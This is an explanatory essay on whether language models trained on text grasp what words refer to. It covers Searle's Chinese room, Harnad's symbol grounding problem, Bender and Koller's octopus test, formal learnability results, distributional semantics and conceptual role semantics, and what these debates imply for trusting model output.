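# Do language models trained on text grasp what words are about? The grounding debate and what it means for trusting them

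## What a language model learns from, and what "meaning" could be

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models, and people ask them about contracts, homework and chest pain. The grounding debate is about how the text these models produce relates to the world. When a model completes a sentence with the word "jaundice", for example, does that use of the word have any connection with yellow eyes and diseased livers, or only with other words? Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the answer and about whether it should affect how far anyone relies on the output.

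### One sentence in training

A program first cuts a sentence such as "Her eyes had turned yellow, a sign of jaundice" into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. Tokens can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) treats each token as a whole word for simplicity, and this section does the same, although a real system might well split "jaundice" into two or three pieces.

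The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that locates it in a many-dimensional space. The network's layers adjust these numbers based on the surrounding words, so "yellow" gets different numbers in "her eyes had turned yellow" than in "a yellow taxi". The model uses the adjusted numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Suppose that, early in training, the model processes "Her eyes had turned yellow, a sign of" and gives "infection" a probability of 30% and "jaundice" 5% (the figures are invented). The next token in the text is "jaundice". The training procedure computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, which here is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. It then shifts each of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, by a tiny amount in the direction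 that would have made the penalty smaller. If later rounds raise the probability of "jaundice" to 40%, the penalty falls to about 0.9. Even when the right token is the most probable, some penalty remains unless its probability is 1.

Repeated at every position, this teaches the model the probability of whole passages, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

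P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model could not learn language just by counting how often each sequence of words occurs. Schüle points out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table of all ten-word sequences could need up to 10⁵⁰ entries, and almost none of those sequences occurs in any library. Embeddings avoid this problem by giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. What the model learns about "jaundice" therefore carries over to sentences with its technical synonym, "icterus", including sentences nobody has written yet. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) connect this with distributional semantics, an older approach from linguistics that treats the contexts in which a word occurs as a guide to its meaning.

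Next-token prediction is a narrow task that includes many others. The best continuation of a question about the capital of France is "Paris", and the best continuation of a request for a translation is the translation. But the correction compares the model's output only with the next token of the text, never with a patient's condition. If the sentence about yellow eyes had ended "a sign of excellent health", the same procedure would have pushed the model towards that ending. It didn't end that way because people who write about yellow eyes have often seen them, or have read others who have.

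Today's assistants also undergo post-training, which is further training on, for example, human ratings of answers or tasks whose answers can be checked. Schüle doubts that this changes much in how a model represents language, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can help connect a model's states to the world. Many current systems also take in more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for models that process images, computer code and commands to other software as well as prose. The model that learns from text alone remains the test case of the debate because it has the least that could connect it to the world.

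### Being about something, understanding it, getting it right

Much of the literature conflates three questions: whether a model's internal states and outputs are about anything or only the reader supplies a subject for them, whether the model understands language, and whether its answers are reliable. Schüle's introduction moves directly from understanding to trustworthiness and "hallucination", the production of false statements in fluent prose. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, argue only that a model's states can be about things. They take no position on whether models understand, and they think such states would probably not be enough for understanding.

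Reference, understanding and accuracy can occur separately. A map of Paris refers to Paris without understanding anything, and it still refers to Paris if it is sixty years old and shows a street that no longer exists. A laboratory analyser that measures bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, has no understanding either, but hospitals rely on it daily. A first-year medical student understands the sentence "this patient has jaundice" and may still be wrong about the patient. As Coelho Mollo and Millière stress, a state that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it. So a proof that a model's words refer would not by itself show that its answers are true. If the words were proved not to refer, we still wouldn't know how often acting on the model's answers leads to good results.

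### Knowing the word and knowing the thing

Form is the observable side of language, such as the letters of "jaundice", its sound, and the tokens that stand for it. Object-level meaning is what words and sentences are about, and reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out. "Jaundice" refers to a yellowing of the skin and the whites of the eyes caused by too much bilirubin in the blood. Text-only training data consist of form, and the dispute is over what else a system can learn from them.

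The Italian philosopher Diego Marconi split the ability to use a word in two. *On the Structure of Lexical Competence* (Marconi, 1995) says that inferential competence rests on knowledge of how words relate to words, and referential competence on knowledge of how words relate to the world, "as mediated by perception". Someone with inferential competence in "jaundice" can define it, give "icterus" as a synonym, and conclude from "he has jaundice" that his bilirubin is raised. Someone with referential competence can look along a row of patients and say which of them has it. Clinicians know that eating large quantities of carrots can turn the skin yellow but, unlike jaundice, leaves the whites of the eyes white. Inferential competence is enough to state this rule, but applying it to a patient also requires the referential competence to recognize whether the eyes are yellow.

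People have inferential and referential competence in different proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) describes a zoologist who knows manatees from books and can describe them better than a layman, though a layman who has lived among manatees may recognise one more quickly. The entry also reports that some neurological patients have lost much of their referential competence but kept their inferential competence, while others show the reverse. These cases make it less strange that a machine might have one without the other. But the patients once had the skill they lost, so their cases don't show that a model trained only on text could develop inferential competence without ever having had referential competence.

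Language models are strong on the inferential side. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner cite the models' excellent definitions, paraphrases and summaries, and their results on tests of whether one statement follows from another. They call the question of referential competence more controversial. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) grants text-only models "some" knowledge of meaning, like that of a person who knows a few things about aardvarks but could not point one out.

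If referential competence, as Marconi defines it, depends on perception, a system that receives only text lacks it by definition. But people can use a word to refer to something they couldn't recognise. A man who wouldn't recognise jaundice can still refer to it when he asks his doctor whether his new tablets cause it. Marconi's theory deals with what individuals can do, but a word's meaning in a public language also depends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, on communal norms and on speakers' deference to people who know more. Whether a model could take part in those practices is a separate question from whether it could recognise a patient with jaundice.

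### The room and the dictionary

The debate began with two thought experiments that predate today's language models. In the first, the American philosopher John Searle argued against the claim, which he called "strong AI", that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. He was responding mainly to a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader will answer no, although this isn't stated in the story, and the program would give the same answer.

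Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, the symbols he returns answers, and the rules a program. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and to an observer they look as competent as his answers to questions about English stories. If a story described a woman with yellow eyes, he could hand back the characters for "jaundice" without knowing that he had named an illness. Searle argues that he has everything a computer could get from the program and still understands no Chinese, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

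The best-known objection that Searle collected is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also contains the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can argue that a person might carry out a process that has properties he lacks, so Searle assumes what is in dispute when he infers from the man's lack of understanding that nothing the man carries out understands. Searle responds that his critics also assume what is in dispute, because they conclude that the system understands from its good answers, and the example questions whether good answers are enough. Behaviour can't settle the disagreement because the thought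 experiment stipulates that the behaviour is perfect.

Searle's reason for denying understanding is partly about reference. He writes that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Ten years later, the psychologist Stevan Harnad took up this point in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks how the symbols in a machine could have meaning of their own, when the marks in a book mean something only because of what is in readers' heads.

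Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up the word for jaundice and finds a string of characters, including those for "skin" and "yellow". She looks up each character and finds more characters, and so on, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. In the easier version of the example, she is learning Chinese as a second language. This is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered dead languages by a similar method. Harnad says they could do so because they already had a first language and experience of the world. In the harder version, she has only the dictionary to learn a first language from, which he thinks is impossible. He compares this version to the situation of a machine that has only symbols.

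Harnad proposes connecting some symbols to the senses, so that symbols are not all defined only by other symbols. A system would need internal copies of what reaches its sensory surfaces, and detectors, mostly learned, for the features that distinguish a category from similar ones. The names of these categories would be the elementary symbols, and the system could combine them into descriptions that define new symbols. A system that already had "skin", "eye" and "yellow" could learn "jaundice" from a sentence, so not every word would need its own link to the senses.

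Harnad's problem was about machines that shuffle arbitrary symbols by explicit rules. Neural networks do not work like that, and he saw them as a candidate for the feature detectors he wanted. A language model is a neural network, and its embeddings are not arbitrary in the way symbols are, because patterns of use have shaped them. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that a version of the problem carries over. Lists of numbers that relate only to other lists of numbers seem no more connected to the liver than the characters in the dictionary were. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) make the same case against language models with their octopus test, in which a clever animal listens in on a telegraph cable. Unlike a dictionary, a body of text consists largely of people's reports and quarrels about things, and only in small part of definitions. Later arguments draw on this difference.

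### Five things called "grounding"

"Grounding" has since come to cover several relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state with the thing in the world that it represents: "jaundice" with the condition.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with perception or bodily action, as with the remembered look of yellowed eyes.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "bilirubin" and "icterus".
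- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with a store of information, for instance a medical database that the system can search.

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. A link from a word to a visual image connects one representation to another without explaining what makes the image an image of jaundice. The same is true of links to other words, to a partner's interpretation and to database entries. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license. If they are right, Harnad's own solution is incomplete. Harnad would be unlikely to accept this, because on his account causes run from the object to the sensory surface and into the detector, which already connects the representation to the object. But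 then the causal history grounds the representation, and its sensory character matters less than he supposed. It is therefore at least possible that words could be connected to the world without eyes or hands.

### A divided field

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The figure was 67% for models with access to images, sensors and the like. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests can measure understanding, so a fair number of respondents must have thought that a model could learn to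 understand language from text even though text-only tests couldn't measure that understanding.

These numbers are old and imprecise. They come from 327 people, about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to represent. In the United States, 61% agreed with the text-only statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily over-represented, so the even split may overstate agreement across the field. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to apply their own sense of the word, so two people who gave opposite answers may have disagreed only about the definition.

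Søgaard (2025) tries to define the disagreement more exactly by sorting positions on three questions. They differ on whether they ascribe meaning to the bare language model or to the chatbot produced by training on feedback, whether that meaning is inferential or referential, and whether any reference comes from causes inside or outside the system. He counts sixteen possible combinations and finds that authors have defended five. He defends a sixth, the most generous, in which bare models and chatbots alike have both kinds of meaning, and internal and external causes both contribute to reference.

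## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, are the best-known opponents of a position like Søgaard's. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on. They were writing against colleagues and journalists who had begun to say that models such as Google's BERT "understand" language.

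### The premises

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation in the mathematical sense, that is, a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to convey. The relation M contains the pair (e, i) if someone can use the expression e to convey the intent i, and a hearer understands e by working out i. Linguists also speak of conventional meaning, which an expression keeps in every context, and this gives a second relation between expressions and conventional meanings. Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) illustrates the difference with a woman who wonders aloud whether to take her umbrella and asks if it is raining. By convention, the answer "yes" means that it is raining. The man who gives it may also be advising her to take the umbrella, but he can later deny having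 said so.

The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning, whether conventional or intended, links form to something outside language.
2. The data from which a pure language model learns contain only form.
3. No learner can pick up a relation from data that show only one side of it.

It follows that a pure language model cannot learn meaning. To use the earlier example, the model receives the word "jaundice" many thousands of times in training but is never shown a yellowed eye.

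The first premise is a definition, which anyone who locates meaning in the use of words will reject. The second looks true by stipulation. Most of the dispute is about the third, which Bender and Koller support mainly with thought experiments. They also cite evidence that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds in brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from television or radio. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Television supplies pictures along with speech, so the children who watched it failed despite having more than form, and they lacked somebody to interact with.

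### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and in time it predicts B's replies with great accuracy. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

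Bender and Koller accept that O could make small talk, producing new sentences like those B used to send, because small talk is mostly social and only needs to be coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O cannot build it because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may have noticed that A's message is worded like earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B often answered with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that a person wrote the reply and she supplies the meaning herself.

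Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O has no idea what she is talking about, and Bender and Koller say it would fail to pass for B at this point.

### "Stochastic parrots"

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its slogan. Most of the paper is about the energy and money that large models consume, training sets too big for anyone to document, and the prejudices those sets contain. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes up in an explanation of why people find generated text coherent. Readers are used to text from people who mean something by it, and they read a model's output in the same way. The paper describes the model as stitching together sequences of forms from its training data according to probabilities ("stochastic" means governed by chance),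 "without any reference to meaning".

Bender and colleagues used "stochastic parrot" for a model that stitches language into new sequences, though people often take the phrase to mean that models only repeat sentences they have read. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes a co-author of the Bender paper who uses "parroting" for the training procedure, in which the model follows a text and earns a reward for predicting the next piece. Bender and colleagues worried about the output because it is fluent, and they did not claim that it is useless or easy to recognise as empty. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them".

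On meaning, the 2021 paper mostly relies on Bender and Koller's argument and on experiments in which models did badly after researchers removed accidental clues from a test. It also makes the bold claim that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This goes further than the premises above, which concern what the training data contain. Researchers can investigate what a model builds inside itself from those data.

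### What became of the prediction

Bender and Koller use the octopus story to argue, as a matter of principle, that O does not know what "coconut" refers to. They also predict that O's ignorance will sooner or later show in what it types. They write that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Searle needed no such prediction, because he assumed that his room gave perfect answers.

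They tried the idea on GPT-2, a text-only model OpenAI had released in 2019. When they typed in A's plea about the bear, it continued: "You're not going to get away with this!" With a more elaborate prompt, in which a survivalist gives the advice, one continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

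The claim about arithmetic failed within the year. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave Bender and Koller's prompts to GPT-3, a larger model that also learned by predicting text, and that it got the arithmetic right. After some rewording, it also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Bender and Koller expected vague pleasantries about the catapult, but models now give usable instructions. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* points out that some models trained only on text can explain how to build one. It adds that such models have been tested on everyday physical problems, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle, though choosing the right answer to a question like that is easier than improvising a weapon.

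GPT-3 in 2020 is better evidence than current assistants, because post-training and, often, images have given those assistants more to learn from than O had.

In the argument's defense, Julian Michael, who is sympathetic to both sides, says the story was meant to illustrate the thesis, not to serve as a diagnostic test. He quotes Bender as saying that she wanted to show what is missing from a model's input. He also doubts that GPT-3's advice is strong evidence, because someone had to work to elicit it and the training data almost certainly contained guidance on handling wildlife, whereas the bear scenario was supposed to require a solution that nobody had written down.

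That is a fair point about one prompt, but it works less well as a general defence. Koller agreed in the same discussion that unrestricted conversation would "eventually" expose a learner that had only form, and no number of passed tests can refute a claim about what will eventually happen. Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They admit that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, their conclusion would seem to be in doubt, but they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. The same could be said of the tasks involving sums, catapults and bears. This reply protects the claim of principle, but the claim then no longer predicts which tasks a model will get wrong. Someone deciding whether to act on a model's advice about a bear, or a rash, has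 to find out how good its advice on such things has been.

### Java without the outputs

In their second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no machine to run it on and no examples of any program's output. It is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they say nothing in the code shows the model what that function is. They admit that the test is unfair, and their point is that the training data lack what it requires.

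But code on GitHub does contain examples of outputs. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code. A unit test might check that a function called "square" returns 9 when given 3. As Julian Michael observes, a model trained to predict the "9" is in effect being trained to compute the function, and nobody needs to mark the line as special. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could in principle learn the meaning of Java from unit tests. They add that the learner's designer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, and that it would then have "partial grounding" in addition to form.

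In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically how much a learner could get from such assertions. Their learner may ask an infallible oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is generous, since real text contains answers to few such questions, and some of those answers are wrong. The learner succeeds if it can assign every expression a representation that can be used to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

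They prove that it can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, where "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the list becomes the learner's representation of "2+6". "4+4" gets the same representation, and "2+7" gets a different one. The search always ends because the list includes "2+6" itself.

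The second theorem concerns languages in which the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programs, each of which checks whether some number n is smaller than a secret number M. M is the same throughout a language but differs between languages. In one language M is infinite, so the check is always true. Suppose the learner has tested values of n up to 1,000 and the result was true every time. These results are the same whether M is infinite or 1,001, so the learner must give the check the same representation in both languages. Yet at n = 5,000 the check is true in the first and false in the second. The same problem arises however many values the learner tests, so no learner can master the whole family with a finite number of tests.

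The proof counts a learner as successful only if it makes no errors, however large the numbers are. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, and about twenty questions are enough for a limit of a million. The proof also assumes that the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely.

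Another reason not to rely on the theorem in this debate is that a learner who could run the programs would be no better off. The learner would still not know the size of M. Each run would show only whether one particular n is below M, which the oracle already shows, and a thousand runs would leave the same two possibilities open. The theorem therefore shows a limit on learning from finitely many examples of any kind, and gives no particular reason to think that text is the problem.

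The positive theorem also has a limit. A learner that gives "2+6" and "4+4" the same representation has learned that they mean the same thing, but not that they stand for the number eight. Merrill and colleagues concede to Bender and Koller that if meaning consists of referring to things in the world, a system without grounding does not have it.

### Text by people who have seen bears

Ordinary prose also contains something like unit tests. O listened to two people chatting, and nothing in the story suggests it had heard of bears before the emergency. A language model is trained on survival manuals, accident reports, building instructions and case histories, whose authors mostly tried to describe how things are. When a manual gives the steps for lashing two poles together, their order reflects how rope and wood behave. The third premise overlooks this kind of evidence. As Julian Michael argues,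 a learner can sometimes infer what it never observes from traces in what it does observe, and machine-learning systems regularly do so.

He extends the octopus story to show what would still be missing. Suppose that O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these scales is. It swims to the surface, and A shows it a few examples from each scale. It can now pick out lavender, which nobody has ever shown it. He says that O learned the word partly under water and partly on land. If so, text could supply most of what goes into knowing the meaning of a word, and the premise would hold only for the last step, connecting that knowledge to the world. In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded that it is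 not obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but that nobody has a definitive reason to think they could not.

Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. This argument is not decisive, because memorising is not the only alternative to understanding. Embeddings already let a model handle sentences that nobody has written before.

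Bender and Koller concede that a learner that exploits unit tests has partial grounding, which causes more trouble for their argument. Unit tests are text. If learning from them gives partial grounding, so does learning from the reports and instructions in ordinary prose, and then hardly any real model learns from form alone in the sense of the second premise. They also exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension exercises, because these specify how one piece of text bears on another, and they think that records of which utterances succeeded in a dialogue could teach some meaning. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers are much like such records. By their own account, then, the argument applies to the bare model, and it needs further steps to apply to the assistants people consult.

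Other sceptics accept that text is full of information about the world and deny that this helps. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that models circumvent the grounding problem by living off text that people have already grounded. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the arrows between them, to draw two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions about the world. On one route the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other she prompts a model and interprets its output. The model's answer to a question h is sound if it contains nothing that the human route would not have yielded:

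P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, it failed the condition because the airline's documents did not support the policy. A sound answer can still be false if it repeats a mistake in the reliable texts. Correct programming advice from a shop's customer-service bot is unsound, because the shop's documents contain nothing about programming.

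People in this diagram have an extra arrow, for experience, that runs directly to the world, and models do not. The people who wrote the texts have seen snow and answer to others for what they say about it, while a model picks up the regularities that this leaves in their writing. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model inherits the results of grounding without being able to ground words itself. The mathematics does not establish this, because they drew the diagram without an arrow from the world to the model. They also allow that a person may be connected with Paris through documents alone, so their conclusion depends on their view that the reader must belong to a community of people who perceive things and hold one another to account. The missing arrow also does not show how often a model will be wrong. They call hallucinations intrinsic to the architecture, but by their own condition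 a model without any experience could give sound answers to nearly every question.

Harnad, who posed the grounding problem in 1990, replied in December 2025 to the claim that language models circumvent it. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he agrees that models have no grounding but thinks "circumvent" is too kind a word, because they are cheating with a superhuman set of crib notes. He also thinks the experience arrow is too thin an account of grounding. To ground a word, he argues, a system must be able to act on what the word refers to, and must have learned through trial, error and correction which actions suit which kinds of things. That takes a robot's senses and limbs. Studies of dictionaries suggest that about a thousand words learned this way could be enough to define all the rest, but in his view a language model has not grounded even one.

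On Harnad's account, people can still learn what words mean from a language model. A definition works if the learner has already grounded the words in it, whether or not its source has. A student can therefore learn what jaundice is just as well from a model as from a teacher, provided that the definition is correct.

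## The view that patterns of use carry meaning

Harnad, like Bender and Koller, holds that a word has meaning only if something connects it to what it stands for. An older tradition in linguistics and philosophy starts from how people use a word alongside other words. If that tradition is right, a model trained on text has the main ingredient of meaning, because it learns patterns of use.

### Counting the company a word keeps

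In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. This is the distributional hypothesis. Its best-known wording is from the British linguist J. R. Firth in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." On its own, the hypothesis leaves open what meaning is.

To apply it, a researcher has to measure how strongly two words go together. Plain counts mislead, since "fever" appears near "the" far more often than near "infection". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

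PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) is the probability that a short stretch of text, say ten words, contains the word a, and P(a, b) is the probability that it contains both a and b. Suppose that in some collection of medical writing "fever" has a probability of 0.02, "infection" 0.05 and the pair 0.004 (the figures are invented). If the words occurred independently, they would appear together with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. They appear together four times as often as that, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A stretch that contains "fever" has a 20% chance of containing "infection", compared with 5% for stretches in general.

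A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they occur together less often than that. The formula gives minus infinity for a pair that never occurs together, and later calculations can't use that value. A common fix is to replace every negative value with zero. Although this fix is crude, *Why So Down?* (2019) recounts that it yielded better word embeddings than other ways of weighting the counts.

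### From a table to an embedding

A table of PMI values for 50,000 words has 2.5 billion cells. Compression replaces it with a short list of numbers for each word, and a very small table is enough to show how (the values are again invented):

| | infection | thermometer | plaster | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| pyrexia | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| fracture | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

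The rows for "fever" and "pyrexia", the technical term for fever, are both multiples of the pattern (2, 3, 0, 0). The row for "fracture" has the pattern (0, 0, 3, 2). A computer that has stored these two patterns can rebuild the table from only two numbers per word, called the word's embedding: (1, 0) for "fever", (1.1, 0) for "pyrexia" and (0, 1) for "fracture". The embeddings of "fever" and "pyrexia" are almost the same, although doctors seldom write both words in the same sentence.

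Real tables don't fit so neatly. The standard method, singular value decomposition, keeps the few hundred patterns that best account for the table. The table rebuilt from them is slightly wrong everywhere, which is partly an advantage because it smooths out chance features of the text collection and gives plausible values to pairs of words that, by chance, never appear together in it.

Latent semantic analysis, a technique from the 1990s, compressed tables of word counts in this way. Word2vec appeared in 2013. In its best-known version, a small neural network learns to tell a word's real neighbours from k words drawn at random. A year later, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that this amounts to compressing a table with the entries PMI(a, b) − log k. Their proof assumed embeddings long enough to reproduce the table exactly, so it left out the compression. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized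 Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reaches the same formula without that assumption. Predicting a word's neighbours and counting them therefore give much the same result. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use this link to calculate in advance the shape that embeddings of related words will form, such as a circle for the months.

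The words that appear near a word are a limited guide to its meaning. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" appear near almost the same words, so an embedding built from co-occurrence places them close together, even though one means high blood pressure, the other means low, and confusing them would endanger patients. A language model has to distinguish them better than this because it predicts what comes next in a particular passage. After "her blood pressure was 80 over 50, a clear case of", "hypotension" is likely and "hypertension" is not.

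### Meaning as a role

The philosophical claim that goes with these methods is much bolder than Harris's hypothesis. Conceptual role semantics is the view that the meaning of a word or concept is its role in relation to other concepts and in reasoning. A stock example is the law f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can say little about what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it are hardly meaningless.

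Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this theory to language models. They criticize Bender and Koller for assuming that reference is the key to meaning, and give cases where it seems not to be. "Justice" and "wit" have no object anyone could point to. A "perpetual motion machine" cannot exist, yet people understand the phrase well enough to explain why. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this, so the two expressions can't have meant the same thing to people before then.

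Some of these cases are stronger than others. The Venus example shows that meaning involves more than reference, but reference could still be necessary. "Perpetual motion machine" gets its meaning from "motion" and "machine", and Harnad's theory already allows people to use words they have grounded to describe things they have never encountered. "Justice" and "prime number" are harder for his theory to explain.

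Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be a barcode, or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People can tell that all of these would be stamps, even though nobody learned the word by considering such cases, because a stamp is roughly what you pay for and attach to a letter so that it will arrive. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, the concept of a stamp adjusted and nobody had to relearn it. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that this role determines what the word refers to, and not the other way round.

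Reference still has a place in this account, as one optional part of a concept's role. Like colour, it matters for some words and not for others. Bender and Koller's octopus, which has never seen a coconut, lacks part of the role of "coconut", but people who used the word "water" before anyone knew about H₂O also lacked part of its role, and the word still meant something to them. On this view, meaning comes in degrees, and Bender and Koller are wrong to demand a yes or no answer.

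Piantadosi and Hill argue against Bender and Koller's third premise much as Julian Michael did. People's concepts produced the text, they say, and learners often work back from an effect to its cause. Astronomers could build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Mathematicians have also proved that a record of a single quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. More recently, AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs, even though its training data contained no zinc ions. These examples show that we can't determine what a learner will find in its data by listing what the data leave out, though they don't prove that text contains enough to recover the roles of human concepts. Piantadosi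 and Hill therefore want researchers to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another.

In 2022 they offered two kinds of evidence. The first was that distances between a model's embeddings match people's judgements of how similar words are. The second was that models can perform tasks such as answering questions and solving quantitative problems. The tasks are the better evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, and closeness between embeddings reveals little about either. "Hypertension" and "hypotension", for example, can have similar embeddings even though they support opposite inferences about a patient's blood pressure.

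### Norms instead of links

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, goes further and denies that language models have a grounding problem to solve. He finds in Bender and Koller a correspondence picture of language, in which words have meaning because they map onto things, so someone has to explain the mapping. He prefers a pragmatic picture, taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Robert Brandom, in which language is a social practice with rules for correct use. "This is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because English speakers have norms for using the first to make claims and no norms for using the second. On this view, a model can infer these norms from the patterns they leave in what people write, and there is no further link between words and things to look for.

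He also has the octopus listen to two more islanders, experts who talk only about fighting off bears with sticks. The octopus could then give A good advice without receiving any new kind of input.

Gubelmann argues that grounding looked like a problem to Harnad because Harnad was asking about the symbols of a supposed inner language of thought. Nobody speaks that language, so no norms of use can give its symbols a meaning. The problem would arise for a language model only if there were good reason to think that it also runs on such inner symbols. Gubelmann saw no such reason in 2024, partly because models were poor at systematic deduction, but he accepted that later findings could change this. Models have since become far better at deduction, which weakens this part of his case.

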